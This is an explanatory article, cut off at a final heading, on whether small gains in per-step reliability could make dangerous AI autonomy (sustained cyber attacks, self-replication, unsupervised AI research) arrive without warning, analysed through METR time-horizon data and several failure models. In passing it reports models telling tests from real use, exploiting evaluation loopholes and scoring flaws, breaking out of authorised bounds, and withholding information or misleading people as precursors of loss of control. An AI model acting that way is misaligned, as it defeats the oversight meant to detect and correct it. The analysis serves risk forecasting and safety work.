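# Whether reliability threshold effects leave warning time before dangerous AI autonomy

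## What would count as warning before dangerous AI autonomy?

AI autonomy is an AI system's ability to carry out long tasks without human guidance. It is commercially valuable but dangerous in some fields, since a system that can repair a large program unaided has many of the skills needed to break into one. Because a long task succeeds only if nearly every step does, a small rise in the reliability of each step can greatly increase the share of long tasks the system completes. This is called a threshold effect. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such an effect could make a dangerous ability appear with little or no warning. They disagree about both the facts and what counts as warning.

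### Agents, steps and long tasks

An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Software called a scaffold passes the model's instructions to a tool and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. Each pass through this loop is one step, such as opening a file, running a command or trying a password.

Counting steps is awkward, because one agent may do with a single command what another does with ten. David Rein, a researcher at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), told Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the number of actions in a task is close to what METR wants to capture, but very hard to pin down. METR, which tests the most capable AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues,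 2025) gives examples. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by writing custom code for a graphics chip takes eight hours.

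A task also counts as long only if its steps depend on one another. On METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often seemed to have the skills for individual steps but to fail at stringing them together.

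### Which abilities are dangerous

Dangerous autonomy covers three abilities. One is carrying out a sustained cyber attack, in which an agent breaks into a network, moves through it, keeps its access and reaches a goal with no human operator. According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report still concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could help at many points in an attack but could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage sequences without people. Agents lost track of where they were and failed to recover from simple errors. Later that year, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* described several incidents in which frontier models broke out of their bounds and acted against real systems without authorisation.

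Another warning sign would be the ability to self-replicate. An agent that had it could copy itself to other computers, obtain the computing power it needs and keep running while people try to shut it down. Kwa and colleagues list self-replication and adaptation outside human control among the highly complex actions that a sufficiently capable AI could perform.

The remaining ability is running AI research without people. It harms nobody directly, but an agent that can design experiments, run them and build better models could make the other abilities arrive sooner and shorten the time between the release of one frontier model and the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that progress before 2030 could accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research.

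All three differ from loss of control, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines as a hypothetical state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. Dangerous autonomy is an ability that would make loss of control possible. A criminal can use the same ability by giving orders to a fully obedient agent, so a model's good behaviour is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

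### How METR measures a time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. To find these times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt its tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the figure. For their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, and used researchers' estimates for the 21 tasks without a human time.

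Then come the agents. METR's staff choose a scaffold and tune it on a small set of practice tasks, a stage they call elicitation because it aims to draw out the model's best performance. On the main set they launch six independent runs per task, about a thousand runs in total (the 2025 paper used about eight per task), and score each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. Finally the staff fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

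$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and $h$ and $\beta$ are two numbers that the fit finds for each agent. When $t$ equals $h$ the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls as tasks grow longer. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives the reading at any other success rate:

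$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. In practice, Kwa and colleagues found it was four to six times shorter. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in their study, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and that ratio would put its 80% horizon between 18 and 28 minutes.

A time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the work, measured by how long it takes people, rather than how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, and an agent can also run for days and achieve nothing. METR compares its human testers to a new hire or a freelancer with no knowledge of the project, so an expert who knows the project could need much less than two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors and to the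 people who maintained the code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

The figure also does not carry over from one kind of work to another. A January note by one of the paper's main authors (METR, 2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A software horizon is thus weak evidence about, say, an agent's ability to rent servers through a web page made for humans. Most of METR's tasks are too short for the newest models. METR calls its readings above 16 hours unreliable, and the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

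### Warning time and the five dates

Intelligence services use a method called indications and warning, in which analysts list in advance the signs they would expect to see before an attack and then watch for them. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes the same method for loss of control of AI. An indication here is an observable sign, such as partial or occasional success at a task, that comes before dependable success. Warning time is the time between a sign that would justify action and the point at which the dangerous ability is usable.

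How much of the warning time anyone can use depends on the gaps between five dates. The first is when the ability exists in some model, which may be unreleased. The second is when somebody observes it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Testing also takes time, at least one to two weeks for a METR measurement, and METR does not cover every model. After its May 2026 update, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a published time horizon.

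A warning may be published later than it is discovered, because the people who know about it may be unable or unwilling to share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders could therefore read the conclusions but lacked most of the evidence needed to check them.

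Then somebody has to decide to act. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Existing rules can shorten this stage. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point to California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, both of which address loss of control. The last date is when protection is in place, meaning that operators have patched their software, the developer has added safeguards, or a government has a working emergency plan of the kind that RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* recommends.

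The steps between detecting a precursor and having protection in place can happen in different orders. For example, a company may act on a private result months before it publishes anything, or never publish at all. A precursor gives enough warning only if the protection it prompts is ready before the full ability is usable. Suppose, using invented intervals, that measuring a precursor takes two weeks, publishing the result one month, deciding what to do three months and building the protection six months. If these steps happen one after another, protection arrives ten and a half months after the precursor. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, it will have grown nearly threefold by then. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) gives a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, and at that rate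 the horizon will have grown about fivefold. In both cases, a sign that appears when agents can handle tasks half as long as the dangerous length would come too late.

### How often an attempt has to succeed

"The agent can do it" may mean once in many attempts, about half the time, or dependably, and different dangers need different degrees.

A low success rate is enough when attempts take little effort and failures have no consequences, as when an attacker probes thousands of machines for a way in. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Independence is a strong assumption, though. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts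 would help mainly with that last group.

An AI system that succeeds about half the time is very useful when a person or an automatic test can easily tell good results from bad ones. Much AI research works this way, as long as people are still there to discard the failures.

Reliability matters when one mistake can ruin the whole task. A single clumsy command can expose an intruder who must stay hidden in a network for weeks, and an agent that runs a research programme alone has nobody to catch its errors. METR said in its January note that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, namely those where reliability is critical and checking is hard. Self-replication needs different levels of reliability at different stages. One lucky attempt may be enough to get a copy out, but keeping it supplied with computing power for months takes dependability.

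An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and $\beta$ set to 1, METR's formula gives a 98% horizon of about two and a half minutes and a 1% horizon of 198 hours, nearly five working weeks. Neither figure deserves much trust, because two fitted parameters cannot describe both ends of the curve well. Measuring the ends directly is also hard. According to the January note, a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. At the other end, if an agent has a 1% chance of success on a task, six runs will include a success only about 6% of the time.

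What counts as warning depends on how reliably an AI must perform a task to cause harm. If it must succeed consistently, occasional successes are a warning, and they may be visible for some time before the AI is reliable enough to be dangerous. If a single success is enough to cause harm, any warning has to come from partial progress, such as completing the early stages of the task.

### The two positions

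On one view, a dangerous ability could arrive within a single model generation. An agent has to get nearly every step of a long task right, so it can fail almost every time until a modest gain in reliability makes success common, and earlier tests may show little except failure. Supporters of this view can cite the jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, and in January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, measured about 12 hours. Cotra does not take that number literally, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written within weeks of the forecast, concludes that the forecast was much too conservative. If horizons can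 more than double between consecutive releases, a model that fails at a dangerous task may have a successor that often succeeds, leaving only a few months to react.

On the other view, warning signs would come before dangerous autonomy. Success falls off gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent that will eventually complete a long task reliably should complete it occasionally before then, and shorter versions earlier still. Kwa and colleagues found a steady exponential trend in task length over six years, with a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). Greenblatt judged that progress in the first eight months of 2025 was somewhat faster than the historical rate but included no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up their training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* makes a similar case that loss of control happens incrementally.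 A model might first withhold information, later actively mislead people, and only then act against their intentions. People who hold this view expect such precursors to appear, and worry more about whether anyone will look for them and act in time.

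## Why could small gains in reliability make a long task suddenly possible?

Suppose a task has $n$ steps and an agent gets each one right with probability $p$. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake, so that one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then gets the first two steps right with probability $p \times p$, the first three with probability $p^3$, and the whole task right with probability

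$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

On a 100-step task, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds only about 0.6% of the time. Raising per-step reliability to 99% increases the success rate to 37%, and raising it to 99.9% increases the success rate to 90%.

| Per-step reliability | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
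| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising per-step reliability by four percentage points, from 0.95 to 0.99, cuts mistakes fivefold. Over 100 steps, the agent makes an average of five mistakes per attempt at 0.95, one at 0.99 and 0.1 at 0.999. Success becomes common once the average falls to about one.

Raising the success rate on a long task from 10% to 90% requires about 22 times fewer mistakes per step, because $\ln 0.1 / \ln 0.9$ is about 22. This factor is almost the same for 100 steps as for 10,000, although the longer task requires higher reliability per step to reach the same success rate. How abrupt the change looks therefore depends on how fast developers reduce mistakes. The 22-fold figure is also a baseline for comparing other models of failure, where a smaller figure means a sharper threshold.

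### The horizon formula

The same equation gives the longest task an agent can manage at a chosen success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set $p^H$ equal to the success rate $s$ and took logarithms of both sides, which gives

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Here $H$ counts steps, unlike METR's time horizon, which counts human working time. At a 50% success rate, a per-step reliability $p$ of 0.95 gives a horizon of 14 steps, 0.99 gives 69 and 0.999 gives 693. When $p$ is close to one, $H$ is roughly $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon.

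This is why progress can look slow on short tests and fast on long ones. An agent needs a per-step reliability of about 0.958 for a horizon of 16 steps, 0.979 for 32, 0.989 for 64 and 0.995 for 128. The gains shrink from two percentage points to one and then to half a point, so progress on a benchmark of short questions would seem to stall even as the horizon kept doubling.

### A test with running totals

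Sinha and colleagues then checked whether models behave this way. To measure execution alone, they gave each model the knowledge and the plan it needed. The knowledge was a dictionary of 100 five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. The researchers then supplied the plan by giving the model one word per turn. Each time, the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total.

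They ran seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer at once without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% reliability would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted longer. The models were almost flawless when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, but they made errors when they had to do both while keeping track of a total.

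The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the simple formula does not allow for. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues edited the chat history. When they corrected all of a model's earlier answers, its accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduced accuracy. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they inserted more of them. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a history full of mistakes makes another mistake a likely continuation. Models with over 200 billion parameters nearly overcame the effect of length but still showed self-conditioning.

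Thinking models, which developers train by rewarding success to reason in writing before they answer, did not show this effect. The accuracy of Qwen3's thinking versions at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This may be because the training weakened their tendency to continue a pattern, or because the software deletes old reasoning, so the model approaches each turn afresh. Telling models to check their earlier answers did not fully solve the problem.

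Thinking also increased how much a model could do in one turn. The measure was the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models tested could not get past six. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four, while R1, its thinking version, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are out of date, but the mechanism is still useful. A change in training removed one source of compounding mistakes and made the longest feasible task many times longer. The task is artificial, though. It has one correct plan, and a run counts as failed after the first error even if the model later corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed labelled failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning.

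### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar arithmetic to METR's results in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Like METR, he measured task length in human working time. His model rests on the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of work, given that it has not failed yet. If that rate is constant, success falls with task length the way a radioactive sample decays:

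$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

$T_{50}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which Ord calls its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Under the model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizons at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough to his curve's prediction, given the noise, and found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer adjustable parameter. Since the 50% and 80% horizons had been doubling at about the same pace, he inferred that the hazard rate had been halving every seven months. At that pace, the success rate on a given task would take about two and a half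 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI systems. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which contradicts the half-life model's assumption that every extra minute of human work adds the same risk of failure. An agent can therefore move from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks with a much smaller gain in ability than it needs to move from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

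An online post, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, offers a rival explanation for the same data. In its model, an agent succeeds if it can do the hardest subtask, and a longer task is more likely to contain a very hard one. The odds of success equal the agent's strength divided by the task's length, in suitable units, so strength must grow 81-fold to lift success from 10% to 90%. This threshold is much gentler than the one in Ord's half-life model. According to the post, Ord's model ignores recovery from small errors, and the rival ignores failures on easier subtasks. Ord replied that he saw his model as a null hypothesis for others to beat.

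### When agents repair mistakes

Real agents can notice an error message and try again. If an agent repairs a share $r$ of its mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step is $(1-p)(1-r)$, and end-to-end success becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ = 0.95 and recovers from a share $r$ = 80% of its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, compared with 0.6% without recovery. With $r$ at 98%, it succeeds 90% of the time, even though it makes mistakes just as often. Recovery therefore makes a long task possible at a lower per-step reliability. It also sharpens the threshold, because a new model can improve both rates at once. If it halves both its error rate and the share of errors it fails to correct, only a quarter as many errors remain.

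Software around the model can also correct mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) broke a million-step task into single steps and had repeated model calls vote on each step until one answer led by a set number of votes. Suppose the required lead is three, votes are independent, and only two answers are possible. On a 100-step task, raising the reliability of each vote from 0.8 to 0.9 then raises the success rate from 21% to 87%. Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires cutting the model's error rate by a factor of only about 2.4, compared with 22 without voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a general theory of such cross-checking, in which errors shrink towards a floor near zero as the chain of steps grows.

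Voting works only if the task divides into small steps with comparable answers and the voters don't all make the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from majority votes on their running totals. In a similar counting task, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that a wrong count persisted in the model's own history. Counting errors disappeared when the researchers stated the exact count before every message, but the effect of a single reminder did not reliably last. An agent working alone would have no one to supply the correct count.

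*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how well agents recover from errors on their own. It traces the errors in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In one of its examples, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The typical error occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. No response in any run removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs where agents recovered, and an AI model did the labelling. The results still suggest that agents had a lot of room to improve at recovery, and that a model that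 started using such evidence could improve quickly.

### When failures cluster

The simple formula also assumes that mistakes are spread randomly across tasks. If an agent instead has a per-step reliability of 0.999 on half of its 100-step tasks and 0.901 on the other half, its average reliability is 0.95, but it completes 45% of the tasks rather than the 0.6% the formula gives. This is because nearly all of its mistakes fall in the less reliable half. When mistakes cluster like this, the overall success rate rises more gradually as the agent improves, because some tasks become achievable earlier than others.

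Failures in METR's data cluster. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian which found that when an agent attempts the same task several times, its runs all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, that would happen in about 60% of cases. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent errors are "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and that agents tend either to do fine or to go badly off course.

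*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested the formula with 23,392 runs of ten open models on tasks of four lengths. Some weaker models fell faster than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B solved 76% of the short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks four times as long, but it solved only 22% of those. *Beyond pass@1* attributes the gap to correlated errors, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. That cannot be the whole reason. If one mistake is enough to fail a task, further mistakes in the same run do no more harm, so clustering errors at the same average reliability would raise the success rate. More likely, the longer tasks contained harder steps or the error rate rose along the way. The strongest models did not show the same steep drop. DeepSeek V3 solved 93% of short tasks and 85% of long ones, while the formula implies about 74% for the same fourfold increase in length.

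### When the error rate changes during a run

If mistakes become more likely as a task goes on, an agent does well on short tasks but its success rate drops sharply on longer ones. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repetitive jobs without tools, like shifting every letter in a string by one place or adding long numbers. A constant error rate fit none of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain length, between 7 and 344 items, and then dropped faster than the $p^n$ that a constant error rate would give. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the hazard, or the chance of failing at the next step, accelerates over a run.

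Agents with tools show a similar pattern. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) added subtasks to lengthen tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. The performance of GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet declined little at first and then dropped abruptly, at different lengths in different fields. Poor planning and forgotten instructions caused many of the failures, so making individual actions more accurate would not have been enough.

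METR's data at first seemed to show the opposite. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same results:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

$\lambda$ sets the length of task an agent can handle. The hazard stays constant during a task when $k$ is 1, falls when $k$ is below 1, and rises when $k$ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. With $k$ at 0.6, raising success from 10% to 90% takes a 171-fold increase in $\lambda$, so the threshold would be very gradual.

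Zhao showed that this conclusion does not follow from the curve, because the curve compares different tasks of different lengths, not successive stages of one task. If every task has its own constant hazard and some tasks are harder than others, the average over all tasks has the same shape as a falling hazard. Repeated runs can separate the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task does. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, both runs succeeded more often than that, which suggests that the hazard rises during a task.

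The most careful version of this comparison is between runs launched at different times. Zhao could make it for five strong models in the newer dataset, and three gave the same result. That result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human testers. The method also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length, which can't be confirmed from the data. If Zhao is right, $k$ is around 2 for strong models, and the success rate on a task rises from 10% to 90% when $\lambda$ grows less than fivefold.

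Each task may have a sharp threshold at its own level of ability even if the average over 228 tasks rises smoothly. A particular cyber attack is more like a single task than an average, so METR's smooth curve is weak evidence that the attack would become possible gradually, and better evidence that other tasks would become possible first.

### The argument for abrupt arrival

The case for a sudden dangerous ability can now be set out in full.

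1. A dangerous task has many dependent steps, and one unrepaired mistake usually ruins the attempt. This is a claim about the task.
2. If unrepaired mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, end-to-end success is $p^n$. This is mathematics.
3. An agent that makes several unrepaired mistakes per attempt will therefore nearly always fail, and one that makes far fewer than one will nearly always succeed. This is also mathematics.
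4. A single round of training can reduce unrepaired mistakes enough to take an agent from one condition to the other. This is a claim about training.
5. Before that happens, evaluators see only failure on the long task and small gains on short ones, and they don't recognise the danger. This is a claim about testing.
6. A dangerous ability can therefore go from almost never working to usually working between one model and its successor.

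Premise 1 holds for intrusions that must stay hidden, but not for attacks that can easily be retried. The conditions in premise 2 often don't hold, but this doesn't support the gradual view, because recovery from errors and rising error rates both make the threshold on a single task sharper.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which no formula can establish. The best evidence for it here is that DeepSeek's model went from under four steps to over 100 when it learned to reason before answering, although that was on a toy task. Ord's estimate that hazard rates halve every seven months is evidence against it, because under his model the full change would then be spread over several releases.

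Premise 5 is weaker than it looks because $p^n$ also applies to short tasks. If the steps are equally hard, an agent that completes a 100-step task 1% of the time should complete a 50-step version 10% of the time and a 10-step version 63% of the time. An evaluator who runs the shorter versions can estimate how much more reliable the agent must become to complete the full task, but a large enough cut in mistakes could still bring about that improvement before the next test.

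## Can success go from rare to dependable within one model generation?

A new model can turn rare success into dependable success only if its time horizon is much longer than its predecessor's. Ord's half-life model gives the size of the gain. In this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of $T$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability $P = 2^{-t/T}$, so $\ln P = -(t/T)\ln 2$. Suppose one agent completes the task with probability $P_1$ and a later agent with probability $P_2$. Dividing the first agent's equation by the second's removes $t$ and $\ln 2$ and leaves the factor $k$ by which the horizon has to grow:

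$$k = \frac{T_2}{T_1} = \frac{\ln P_1}{\ln P_2}$$

(This $k$ is unrelated to the $k$ in Hamilton's curve.) For a task of any length, raising the success rate from 1% to 50% requires a horizon 6.6 times as long, and raising it from 1% to 90% requires one 44 times as long.

### From multiples to months

The trend in time horizons converts these factors into calendar time, since growth by a factor of $k$ takes $\log_2 k$ doublings. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months when Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's trend in November 2026. The table below also uses METR's original estimate of about seven months.

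| Change in success rate | Growth in horizon | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 2-fold | 4 | 7 |
| 10% to 50% | 3.3-fold | 6 | 12 |
| 1% to 50% | 6.6-fold | 10 | 19 |
| 50% to 90% | 6.6-fold | 10 | 19 |
| 1% to 90% | 44-fold | 20 | 38 |

Developers release models much more often than every ten months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR published its measurements of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 about four months apart. If a new model came out every two and a half months and each stayed on the 3.6-month trend, successive models would complete the same task 1%, 6%, 17%, 34% and 51% of the time. Four more releases would bring the rate to 91%. A tester who made six independent attempts with each model would have about a four-in-five chance of seeing at least one success by the third release, five months before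 the rate reached 50%.

A release far above the trend would shorten this. By Cotra's figures, the horizon grew 2.4-fold from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, compared with the 1.6-fold that the trend would give over that period. Under the half-life model, a 2.4-fold gain raises success rates from 1% to 15%, from 10% to 38%, and from 30% to 61%. A jump of that size can therefore take a model from sometimes succeeding at a task to usually succeeding, but not from almost never succeeding, which would need nearly ten months of progress in a single release.

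### A longer passage under METR's curve

METR's logistic curve falls more gently as tasks get longer, so the horizon has to grow much more to change the success rate by the same amount. Rearranging METR's formula gives

$$k = \left(\frac{P_2/(1-P_2)}{P_1/(1-P_1)}\right)^{1/\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(T_{50}/T_{80})}$$

The large bracket is the factor by which the odds of success grow, which is 99 when the success rate rises from 1% to 50%. The steepness $\beta$ is calculated from an agent's 50% and 80% horizons. For GPT-5, these were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, so $\beta$ is about 0.81. For Opus 4.6, METR's March note gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so $\beta$ is about 0.60. The months below assume a doubling time of 3.6 months.

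| Curve | 1% to 50% | Months | 1% to 90% | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 6.6-fold | 10 | 44-fold | 20 |
| Logistic, GPT-5 | 280-fold | 29 | 4,200-fold | 43 |
| Logistic, Opus 4.6 | 2,300-fold | 40 | 90,000-fold | 59 |

On these figures, occasional successes would appear more than two years before models had an even chance of success. But the estimate relies on a part of the curve where METR has no data. The curve implies that Opus 4.6 has a 1% chance of completing a task that would take a person 27,000 hours, or about 13 working years, and METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours.

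The curve for Opus 4.6 is also too shallow, for a reason METR explained in the March note. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. As a check, METR replaced every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. With those horizons, moving from 1% to 50% success takes less than a 150-fold gain instead of a 2,300-fold one.

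A model's 80% horizon can also fall because the model has improved. According to METR's January note, better results on tasks near the 20% horizon can lower the 80% horizon, because the two ends of the fitted curve can't move separately. A widening gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is therefore weak evidence that a model has become less dependable.

METR predicted results on held-out tasks better when it gave all models the same steepness. With that shared steepness, the factor for Opus 4.6 is about 240, close to GPT-5's, and success takes 28 months to rise from 1% to 50%, still almost three times as long as under a constant hazard.

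Horizon figures alone cannot show which curve is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to AI models' results on mathematical programming puzzles. Both ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. Two curves can therefore give similar estimates of an agent's present ability but differ by years on how long it will take to become dependable.

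### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

The logistic figures describe average success over many tasks of the same length, but a danger may depend on just one of those tasks. Suppose there are 100 such tasks, and each release turns five of them from certain failure into certain success. The average would climb steadily from 0% to 100% over 20 releases, but no individual task would have a partial success rate before it became dependable.

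GPT-5's results were partly like this, since only about a third of the tasks near its horizon gave mixed results. If each task had had a 50% success rate, six independent runs would have given all successes or all failures on only about 3% of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian allow for such differences between tasks by giving each task its own difficulty, which depends on its length, the family of similar tasks it belongs to and a remainder specific to that task. Their success curve for a given length averages over tasks of differing difficulty, so it is flatter than the curve for any one task.

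The split also allows a rough estimate of how long a typical task gives mixed results. On GPT-5's logistic curve, average success rises from 10% to 90% over 7.8 doublings of the horizon. If about a third of tasks are mixed throughout that range, the average task is mixed for a third of it, or 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is about nine months. Under the half-life model, a task would give mixed results in sets of six runs for about 16 months. Real tasks therefore seem to switch from failure to success faster than that model predicts, but on average the switch still takes more than one release.

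Some tasks do switch within one release. METR listed the six publicly available tasks on which Opus 4.5 had scored below 100% and compared its results with those of Opus 4.6:

- Opus 4.6 raised the success rate from 0% to 100% on training a small language model to chat, and from 0% to 83% on finding a formula to fit a set of data.
- On two other AI research tasks, the rate rose from 25% to 100% and from 25% to 86%.
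- On another, it rose from 50% to 100%.
- The remaining task stayed at 0%.

This is direct evidence that an agent can go from no observed success to dependable success in two and a half months. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the answers to the AI research tasks.

The evidence has limits. An agent that scores 0% on eight attempts may already have some ability, since one with a true success rate of 30% would fail all eight about 6% of the time. The AI research tasks mostly involve making a program or a model perform better, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at. METR scores them as pass or fail, so Opus 4.5 may have come close without getting credit.

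The longest tasks gave more warning. METR's suite had 19 tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Its occasional success on the other ten was a visible sign that dependable success might be coming.

### The slightly worse version

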